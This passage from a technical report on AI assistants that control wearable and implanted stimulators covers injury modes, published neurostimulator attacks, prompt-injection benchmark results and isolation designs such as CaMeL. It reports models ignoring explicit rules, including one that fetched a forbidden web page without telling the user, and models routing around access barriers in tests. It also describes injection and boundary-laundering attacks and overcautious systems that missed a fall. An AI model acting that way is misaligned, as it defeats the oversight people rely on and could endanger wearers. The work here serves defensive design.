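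Later summaries don't fill this gap. *The Impact of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Upper-Limb Motor Performance* cites a systematic review that found no added risk from repeated sessions. It also reports that healthy people have had up to 30 sessions, and some patients over 100, without a serious adverse event. But a count of sessions leaves out the time between them, and six sessions in one afternoon are a different exposure from one a day for six days. *Transcranial electrical stimulation (tES) mechanisms and its effects on cortical excitability* describes the usual precautions as keeping stimulation under 60 minutes and under 4 mA. A review of pain trials, *Is transcranial direct current stimulation beneficial for treating pain, depression, and anxiety*, notes that successive stimulation may have its own side effects and that more research is needed.

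A charge of 14.4 C does not imply brain injury. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, a paper on adolescent depression, reports that brain damage in rats required 142.9 A/m² for more than 10 minutes, while human studies typically deliver 0.096 A/m² to the cortex, about 1,500 times less. The pain review gives a smaller but still large margin over clinical use, almost 100 times.

Skin burns are a more realistic worst case. *Transcranial electrical stimulation (tES) mechanisms* reports that they are rare and result from poor contact between electrode and skin. If a sponge electrode dries until only 1 cm² of its 25 cm² conducts, a device that holds the current at 2 mA will produce 25 times the current density in that patch. A treatment guide for children, *Pediatric stroke and transcranial direct current stimulation*, also lists broken skin, reduced sensation and conductive implants as hazards.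 Researchers check for these before they start, but a model that starts a fourth session at midnight does not check for them.

The risk could also be higher than the review's figures suggest. When nobody in a group of *n* people suffers an event, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, or 3 in 1,000 for a group of 1,000. That bound holds only if the reporting was complete, the wearer resembles the volunteers, and the device runs at the settings that researchers chose.

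### The right energy at the wrong time

A muscle stimulator can injure someone even at its normal strength, for instance by bending their fingers while they hold a blade. Limits on current or duration can't prevent this, because any pulse strong enough to be useful can also move the hand.

Timing also matters for the headband, though less. In the aphasia study, the researchers raised the current over 30 seconds. The `set_current` command has no setting for this, so unless the headband adds a ramp itself, the analyst has to assume that the full 2 mA arrives at once, perhaps while the wearer is driving. It could also arrive while she is asleep, when she may not notice the stinging that would otherwise make her take the headband off.

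The designer can find the worst moment by listing what the wearer might be doing when the command arrives and rating how severe the harm would be in each case. For a stimulator that people wear all day, the list has to include using stairs, moving through traffic and handling hot liquids.

### Therapy withheld or stopped

Turning the device off is harmless for the headband, but it can harm patients who depend on their stimulators. Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues warn in *Brainjacking* (2016), a review of brain implant security, that sudden loss of stimulation can cause serious rebound symptoms in Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who notices can often restart the device, so the harm may be brief. It lasts longer if the stop command also disables the patient's controller, or if the model keeps sending the command.

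Therapy can also fail because a device does not act when it should. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* gives the example of malicious input that prevents a seizure alarm. An assistant with permission to silence alerts could cause the same harm without delivering any current.

Even reading an implant's state can do damage if it happens too often, because each exchange uses power. Pycroft and colleagues note that repeated queries can drain the battery early. If the battery isn't rechargeable, the patient then needs surgery to replace the device. The blog post *Securing wireless neurostimulators* (acolyer, 2018) cites an attack that could cut battery life from several years to a few weeks. A model without write access therefore still needs a limit on how often it can query the implant.

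### Gradual change in settings

Suppose the headband's assistant raises the wearer's usual current by 0.1 mA a week because someone planted a note that she has grown used to it. After ten weeks the current has gone from 1 mA to 2 mA. She never felt a sudden change, and a check that compares each session with the previous one would have allowed all ten increases. Comparing each session with the level she first chose would have caught the change by the second or third week.

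Implants make slow changes harder to detect. Closed-loop stimulators adjust themselves in response to signals from the body, so their settings normally change. *Transcending the brain* points out that tampering with such a device may be hard to distinguish from its side effects. Pycroft and colleagues add that implants fail fairly often and that clinicians rarely examine a failed device for the cause. A patient whose symptoms worsen over several months would probably blame the disease. The worst case for gradual change is therefore that the device reaches the most extreme setting it accepts and stays there until someone notices.

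### What researchers have demonstrated on brain implants

Pycroft and colleagues argued that unauthorised control of brain stimulators was a small but real risk to the more than 100,000 people who had received deep brain stimulation. They divided possible attacks by how much the attacker would need to know. An attacker who knows nothing about the patient could switch off the device, drain its battery or raise its output. One who knows the patient's condition and electrodes might worsen movement, cause pain, weaken impulse control or alter mood. In the most ambitious attack they considered, the attacker would stimulate the brain's reward system to reinforce chosen behaviour, but this would require continuous control of the implant and surveillance of the victim.

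Much of their evidence for these effects comes from ordinary treatment, in which clinicians reported them as side effects of particular settings or electrode contacts. These reports are good evidence that a device's permitted range can include harmful settings, but they don't show that an outsider could apply one. By 2016 researchers had taken control of insulin pumps, in one case from 90 metres away, and of implantable defibrillators. Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had attempted their scenarios on a brain implant, and called the threat "still likely theoretical".

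Two years later, Marin, Singelée and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, attacked a widely used commercial neurostimulator in the laboratory. The device's radio messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, and acolyer reports that the researchers could change any of its settings. According to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure, and can be made to kill* (2018), they used the device's programmer, the external unit that adjusts the implant, but argued that an attacker could succeed without one, though more slowly.

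Their work showed that an outsider can change the settings of real hardware. The effect on a patient is still inferred, and sources disagree about how bad it could be. Marin and colleagues, as quoted by acolyer, warned that higher voltage could cause irreversible brain damage or threaten life, while Pycroft and colleagues thought attacks were unlikely to be directly lethal. Both accept that serious harm is possible, so the designer doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.

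Other work relies on simulations or hypothetical models. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* tested eight attacks on a simulated network of part of a mouse's visual cortex. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) built a hypothetical threat model in which the consequences include undesired stimulation and surgery to deal with a disabled implant. They list unwanted movement as unique to brain-computer interfaces, but a muscle stimulator on the forearm can cause it too.

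None of these attacks used a language model. Pycroft and colleagues wrote that gaining access to the implant is an attacker's main challenge, since scientific journals already describe the harmful effects. An assistant that can change the implant's settings would make access much easier for anyone whose text it reads. Most implants' firmware (their built-in software) blocks settings that could damage tissue, and an attacker working through the assistant might be unable to change that. But settings the firmware allows can still worsen tremor or pain.

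### Choosing how much access to give the model

The worst case depends on how much the model can control. There are four levels of access:

| Level | What the model can do | On the headband |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | Read the device's state and advise the wearer | It suggests a session and she presses the button |
| Fixed menu | Choose from complete programs that the maker has tested | It can start "1 mA for 20 minutes" or stop a session |
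| Bounded settings | Choose values within limits that the model cannot change | It can set any current up to 2 mA for up to 20 minutes |
| Free control | Send any value that the hardware can produce | It can request whatever the current source can deliver |

The rule is to give the model the lowest level at which the device still does its job. That level is acceptable only if the worst sequence of commands it allows, sent at the worst moment, causes no harm that lasts more than a few hours after the session. If the level fails this test, the maker must tighten the limits outside the model or choose a lower level. The decision does not depend on how likely an attack is. A maker could defend a slightly different threshold for harm, but should set it before doing the calculations, when there is less temptation to adjust it to suit the product.

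Bounded settings fail this test on the headband because six permitted sessions could burn the wearer through a drying sponge. A menu also fails if the model can start the same program repeatedly. The menu could pass if the headband itself counted the total dose, refused further sessions once it reached a limit, and stopped when contact became poor. Until the headband does all this, the model should only suggest sessions.

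Limiting the model to a menu of tested movements helps less with a muscle stimulator, because even a tested movement can injure someone who is holding a knife. The model should have no write access to the stimulator unless something outside the model can prevent movement at dangerous moments. Free control is acceptable only when the hardware is too weak to hurt anyone, as with a small vibrating motor.

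For a brain stimulator, a model that reads outside content should have no write access, since some permitted settings can cause severe symptoms and stopping stimulation can also do harm. This restriction could limit patients' ability to adjust their own implants at home, which Pycroft and colleagues value, though they warn that too wide a range of settings invites attack and misuse. A patient who cannot use her hands may want the assistant because she can't press a button. The maker could give her a separate switch, operated by eye or breath, that sends its command without going through the model.

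## Why the model's own judgement cannot be the safety barrier

The rule for choosing access assumes that the model will do the worst thing it can. A maker might call that too pessimistic, since current models refuse many harmful requests and ignore most planted instructions, and a filter can screen text before the model reads it. If these protections were good enough, the maker could give the headband's assistant write access to `set_current` and save the cost of building other barriers.

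### The case for relying on the model

Developers have made progress against injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models to resist injections written by an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in third-party content, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480.

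Anthropic reports similar gains. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Its successor, Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

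Gray Swan, a security company, tests models from many developers against collections of attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives mid-2026 results from Gray Swan's benchmark. Figures for newer models come from the company's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

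| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | UA.News |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | Schneier; OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | UA.News |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two figures, probably because the two developers' cards used different sets of attacks. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is too large to be explained by the choice of attacks.

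A wearable would probably use a small, fast model, so results for the largest models may overstate how well it would resist hidden commands. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that one such small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matched Anthropic's bigger models in coding and computer-use tests against attackers who adapt, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

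### What the injection figures leave out

The same model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

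Opus 5 is much more resistant, but some of its protection comes from software around the model. In one test without that software, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% against Opus 5 with extended thinking. The rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, so a device maker can't infer one model's resistance from another's in the same family.

None of these tests involved a stimulator. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra tried to make it steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. These are odd things for an assistant to do while summarising a web page. Starting a session is the headband assistant's normal job, so a planted request for one may look less suspicious than one for a password. Attacks on the headband assistant could therefore succeed more often than the published rates suggest, but nobody can tell how much more often without testing it.

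### Refusals and standing instructions

Refusing a harmful request is a different ability from resisting an injection. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, although both beat it on the Gray Swan injection benchmark. A refusal also depends on the model recognising harm in the request, and `set_current(2, 20)` is usually harmless. Huang and colleagues describe attacks on robots that get past refusals and cause harmful movements. Sometimes the model declines in words but issues the command anyway.

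The maker could also write a rule into the standing instructions, such as one session a day. Models usually follow such rules, but not always. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. In one internal case, a near-final version had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a command-line tool. It reasoned that the rule did not apply, fetched the page and did not tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but these happened without anyone attacking the model. Ignoring a rule in this way is the same kind of failure as the headband's unrequested third session.

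The behaviour is more common in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces where they met a barrier, such as being denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the tests had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the model.

### Whether models can tell a safe operation from a dangerous one

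A model that follows every instruction must still judge correctly whether a command is safe for the hardware. *ElecSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tests this for microcontroller boards, small computers used to control hardware. Each question describes a board and a proposed operation, and the model must answer "safe", "hazardous" or "cannot determine". The correct answer comes from the manufacturer's documents. For example, a 9 V supply is within the Arduino Due's permitted range of 6–16 V but above the 5.5 V maximum of the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010.

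Some questions change only the board. Others put a value close to a limit or leave out a fact that decides the answer. Yang and colleagues gave them to six open-weight models with between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran each model with and without the board's rules in the prompt, and with and without a cap of 100 tokens on the output. The average scores were:

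| | No rules | Board's rules supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No added cap | 40.8% | 51.5% |
| 100-token cap | 45.4% | 55.8% |

Always answering "hazardous" would have scored 48%, and without the rules the average model scored lower. Gemma-3-12B with the rules and the cap scored highest, at 69.5%, but was still unreliable when values were near a limit or facts were missing. Many correct answers were based on the wrong rule. Claude Opus 5 graded a sample of 216 explanations and marked only 29 as applying the right constraint correctly.

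These models are far smaller than the ones in the system cards, and a frontier model would probably do better, but small models are the most likely to run on a phone or a wearable. Supplying the board's rules, as a maker does by writing "never exceed 2 mA" in the headband's standing instructions, helped by about ten percentage points. By contrast, one line of ordinary code that compares the requested current with 2 mA is right every time, even at 1.99 or 2.01 mA.

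The missing facts are a harder problem because code can't supply them either. Neither the model nor the code can detect that a sponge has dried out unless a sensor measures the contact.

### Planted text in a simulated kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, up to three simulated robots did household tasks such as putting food in a fridge. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned the work, chose each robot's actions and judged whether the tasks were complete. None of the 252 runs used filters, and most conditions had only five runs, so the percentages are rough. The planted text was an instruction either to break two objects or to carry out a four-step sequence that left a knife in a closed microwave.

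In the main set of 80 runs with a single robot, the robot completed its own task and avoided the planted goal only six times. In another ten runs it completed both its own task and the planted goal, so a person who checked only that the food had reached the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. The simulator carried out almost every harmful action the model chose, because no program checked the model's commands first.

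Text planted in what one robot saw also affected a second robot. The second robot performed a planted action in all five runs of one experiment and in three of five when the researchers repeated it. The model chose both robots' actions in a single call, so the planted text was already in its context when it chose for the second robot. When the researchers used a separate call for each robot, the second robot performed no planted action in five runs, although the first still followed the text.

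The separate calls worked because they kept the planted text out of the second robot's observations, not because the model's judgement had improved. If a maker adds a second model to check the headband's assistant, and both read the same web page, the second can follow the same planted instructions.

### Caution that misses a fall

A defence can also fail by blocking things it should allow. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and recorded scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of the 17 clips they scored, the system should not have acted, for example because the apparent command came from a television or from one person talking to another. One of these clips showed a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The other three clips showed two genuine commands and a real fall.

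| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for wake words, poses and on-screen text | 14 | 3 |
| One model that takes images or sound | 0 to 4, depending on setup | 0 |
| Several model calls combined | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

All nine setups that used a model missed the fall. The most accurate setup scored 82.4% by blocking every clip. Adding speech transcripts to the vision model made it less safe and led to the four wrong actions in the table. Another model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, although it had seemed cautious because it often asked the user.

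The study is a small pilot, and most of its clips show stray speech or movement rather than an attack. The detectors' row gives expected results, because the researchers did not run any detectors. The study is therefore better evidence about the trade-off than about exact rates. Excessive caution is a minor inconvenience for the headband's wearer, who can press a button, but it could leave someone who depends on a seizure alarm without help.

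People also tire of frequent false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and the headband's assistant reads 200 such items a day, the wearer gets two false warnings a day and will probably stop reading them.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

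In the kitchen study, once separate calls had stopped planted text from spreading, the researchers tried 11 new versions of the text, and none made the second robot perform a planted action. They would have reported a complete defence if they had stopped there, but a twelfth version, which took a different approach, succeeded in one of five runs. In four of the five runs, the second robot's stated reasons repeated the planted story even while it did its normal work.

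The system cards contain both fixed and adaptive tests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a fixed set of prompts and attackers that respond to the model's answers. In the second test, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI's 8.5% figure for injections comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had collected by April 2026. Astra came out in September, so the people who wrote those attacks had probably never tried them on it. Attacks adjusted to Astra might succeed more often.

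Adaptive tests are more informative, but they cover only the methods that the testers know. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". An attacker can also buy the headband and practise at home, as the researchers behind the calendar attacks practised on their own accounts, and the maker would see none of the failed attempts.

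### A filter that misses one attempt in a hundred

Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one miss is therefore:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The chance of at least one success passes one half at the 69th attempt. A stranger who sends one calendar invitation a day would make that many attempts in about ten weeks. With a miss rate of 0.2%, Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 18%.

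Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so more attempts at a hard one added little.

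The formula can also underestimate the risk. Suppose a filter always stops 99 of 100 known wordings and always misses the other, so a wording picked at random has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. Picking at random before each of the 100 attempts raises that to 63%, and sending each wording once is certain to work. The filter's miss rate is the same in all three cases, but an attacker who learns from failed attempts will do better than one who repeats them.

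Devices that run the same model also share its weaknesses. If a wording works on the attacker's own headband, it will probably work on many others, so the maker can't assume that an attack will affect only a few customers. If the model missed 1% of attacks and failures were independent, a message sent to 10,000 headbands would succeed on about 100 of them. Because the headbands share weaknesses, the same message might instead succeed on almost none of them or almost all of them.

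### What training and filters are good for

Training and filters reduce the number of bad commands that reach the barriers below the model. If outside text leads to 1,000 attempts a year to start a session, ten commands get through at a 1% success rate and two at 0.2%. With fewer bad commands, a fault in the headband's dose counter is less likely to matter, and the maker has fewer refused commands to investigate. Training also helps prevent harms that no limit on current can prevent, such as an assistant forwarding the wearer's private messages.

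It makes sense to choose a resistant model and put a filter in front of it, but designers should still base the model's level of access on the worst case. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A score also applies only to one version of one model in one setup. If the supplier withdraws that version or the maker switches to a cheaper model, a single update could raise the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts from 2% to more than 60%, but it would not change a 2 mA limit in the headband's electronics.

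## Keeping outside content away from the control interface

Even if the electronics limit the current to 2 mA, a stranger can still choose when the wearer receives it. To prevent that, the designer must design the software so that untrusted content cannot determine which commands reach the control interface, whatever the model does. This approach, called isolation, is based on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted text.

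Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to reliably guarantee this. Their designs restrict what the agent can do, so isolation always prevents it from doing some things for the wearer that an unrestricted assistant could.

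### No write access while outside text is present

The strongest arrangement never gives a model outside text and write access at the same time. The headband's app could run its assistant in two modes. In reading mode, the assistant can open the calendar, messages and web pages, but the harness blocks every `set_current` call. In control mode, the assistant can start a session, but its context contains only the maker's instructions, the description of the command and what the wearer just typed.

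The harness has to reject calls to `set_current`, because a model can output a command even when that command is left out of its list of commands.

Mistakes are most likely at the switch between modes. Rehberger's delayed attacks on Gemini worked because planted text stayed in the conversation after the block on sensitive tools ended. Control mode therefore has to start with an empty context, without the saved notes or the conversation summary, because either may contain outside text.

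Meta recommends a looser rule called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The headband's original assistant has all three. It would still have all three without access to private data, because the electrode is itself a sensitive system. Designers of a device on the body therefore have to choose between letting the agent read outside text and giving it write access to the device.

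The wearer can't make any request that needs both outside content and the control interface. She can't ask for a gentle session before her next meeting, because the assistant would have to read her calendar to find the meeting. She has to look up the time herself and ask for a session at 2:40. This is a minor inconvenience for the headband wearer, but a bigger problem for somebody who uses an assistant because she can't easily read a calendar.

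### Separate programs for reading and for control

Two modes in one app protect the wearer only if the app clears the context correctly every time. The maker can guard against a mistake by splitting the app into two programs. One, the content assistant, reads the calendar and the web but has no credentials for the headband. The other, the device controller, holds the key to the headband's wireless link and, if possible, has no internet connection. Even if an attacker takes over the content assistant completely, it cannot send commands to the headband. Industrial security standards similarly divide factories into zones joined by guarded conduits.

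How well this works depends on what passes between the two programs. If nothing does, the split is at least as strong as the two modes. But most makers will want the content assistant to be able to propose a session, and then the form of the proposal matters. An ordinary program can easily check a message that is one number from a short list, but it cannot check a sentence that way. If a second language model inside the device controller reads the sentence, the stranger's text has reached a model with write access.

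The split must also hold if a program crashes. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller should never run the model's raw output, even if the program that checks it has stopped working. If the headband's device controller crashes, no session should start.

This means the maker has to write, update and secure two programs. The wearer may have to move between two screens, or wait during the switch from one program to the other.

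### One model that plans and another that reads

Some requests require the system to both read outside content and act, and a weaker arrangement allows them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes material between them.

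Suppose the wearer asks for a summary of her latest message. The privileged model sends the program a command to fetch it. The program stores the message under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`, so the program passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display `$VAR2`, without ever having received the text of the message or the summary.

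Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "morning", "afternoon" and "evening", the program can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on, because none of them can carry an instruction.

This design is weaker than separate programs because outside content and write access are in the same system, and one coding error that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if the user pastes a stranger's text into her request.

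*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another gap in the pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the wrong person.

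The equivalent request on the headband would be "run the session my physiotherapist suggested in her message". The privileged model plans a single call to `set_current`, with the current and duration taken from the message. Text planted in the message can't add a second call, but it can change 1 mA for 10 minutes to 2 mA for 20 minutes.

### CaMeL, step by step

DeepMind's remedy is a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds provenance labels, which record where each value came from. It would handle the physiotherapist's message as follows.

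1. The privileged model receives the wearer's request and a description of the tools. Before either model has read the message, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
message = get_last_message("physiotherapist")
dose = ask_reader("Find the current and duration", message)
set_current(dose.milliamps, dose.minutes)
```

2. An interpreter, the ordinary program that carries out the code, runs the first line. It attaches labels to the message that record its source and who may read it.

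3. The interpreter gives the message to the quarantined model, which has to return two numbers and can't return a sentence instead. Because the numbers derive from the message, they inherit its labels.

4. Before it runs `set_current`, the interpreter checks a policy. Suppose the headband's maker allows only numbers that the wearer typed herself. These came from a message, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks her to approve it.

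The message cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the message. Step 4 addresses the gap in the earlier pattern, where content supplied the values. Willison points out another advantage, which suits a wearable. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own device, and the company that supplies the larger model never receives her messages.

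### How well CaMeL works

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings: an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. The attacks arrive in tool results. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), only two injections succeeded in DeepMind's own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment by following a document's instructions, which DeepMind treats as outside the system's scope. The other was a quirk of scoring, because the benchmark counted the assistant's word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack.

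In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured attack success with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo they adapted for several agents. One agent took the user's request and passed parts of it to specialist agents, for example one for email and another for the calendar. The researchers ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. They set no security policies, so the results measure the protection from fixing the plan in advance, without the check in step 4.

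| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The benefit is clearest in the two models that were easiest to attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would help it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that its score may reflect the weakness of the benchmark's attacks, and that stronger ones might succeed.

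The policy check matters more than this table suggests. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with the check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5, whereas CaMeL blocked every attack with the check on. The two studies used different attacks, so their figures don't conflict, but a maker who leaves out the policies can't count on a rate near 0.2%.

The reruns also exposed a weakness in the fixed plan. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so although the plan was fixed in advance, the file's contents could still determine which tools ran. If the headband's wearer asks her assistant to do whatever her trainer's message recommends, the privileged model could write the same kind of program.

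### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves out

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a "utility collapse" with the policy check on. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a result between these two. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

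Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output that it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output and work out what it contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output before the system worked reasonably well. Writing these descriptions would be a small job for a device with two commands, but a larger one for a general assistant.

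CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because the model has to write a program instead of a single command. A delay of a few seconds before a headband session starts does no harm, but a stop command should never have to wait for a model to write code.

Someone has to write and update the policies. DeepMind's paper, as Willison quotes it, acknowledges that this burdens users and that frequent approval requests tire them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that people find it harder to review an action by voice than on a desktop screen, which is a problem for wearables. A headband maker can at least write the policies once for all customers, because the device has so few commands.

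*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names three gaps in the design. It treats the user's first request as safe, it does not prevent planted text from distorting the answer the user reads, and it leaves side channels open. A side channel is an indirect sign, such as timing, that reveals private information. For example, someone who can see when the headband starts may learn something about a private message that set the start time.

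### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not always protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan.

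The text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to the next, even though no single agent malfunctioned. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounts for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data.

The fix gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction field contains anything from a tool, and labels stay attached to the data as it moves. No attack succeeded against this version. The fix lowered the success rate on ordinary professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

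A headband maker who splits the software into a content assistant and a device controller could make the same mistake by letting the assistant send the controller a sentence such as "the user would like her usual session at full strength". The safest remedy is for the assistant to send only a program number, with no instruction field.

### Simpler patterns

CaMeL is elaborate because it has to serve a general assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. Two of them are Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's approach of writing code before reading anything, and the other four are simpler.

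| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any content | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a checked value, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
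| Context minimisation | The app deletes the user's request after the model has acted on it, before the model writes its reply | Influence the action, but not the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that planning first would barely limit their example email and calendar assistant, because the choice and order of its actions rarely depend on what an email contains. But an attacker could still alter the recipients or the text of what the assistant sends. On a stimulator, the corresponding values would be the current and the duration.

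The action selector suits a device with few functions. The model matches a request in ordinary speech, such as "something mild, please", to an option on a preset menu. The maker has to think of every useful action in advance. This is a serious limit for an office assistant, but the maker of a stimulator should be planning every action in advance anyway.

### A short list of commands

`set_current` accepts any two numbers. Even within the headband's limits, setting the current in steps of 0.1 mA and the duration in steps of one minute allows 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, more than a maker is likely to test on people. A narrow command vocabulary replaces the numbers with a short list of complete, tested settings.

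Wannawas, Shafti and Faisal (2021), in *I am Robot*, did something similar for functional electrical stimulation, which stimulates muscles to restore movement. Their controller learned by trial and reward to bend a volunteer's elbow by stimulating the biceps. It could have varied both the current and the width of each pulse, but changing only the current gave abrupt, irregular responses, and changing only the width soon caused fatigue and discomfort. The researchers instead had the controller choose from 20 ordered intensity levels, each a safe pair of current and width.

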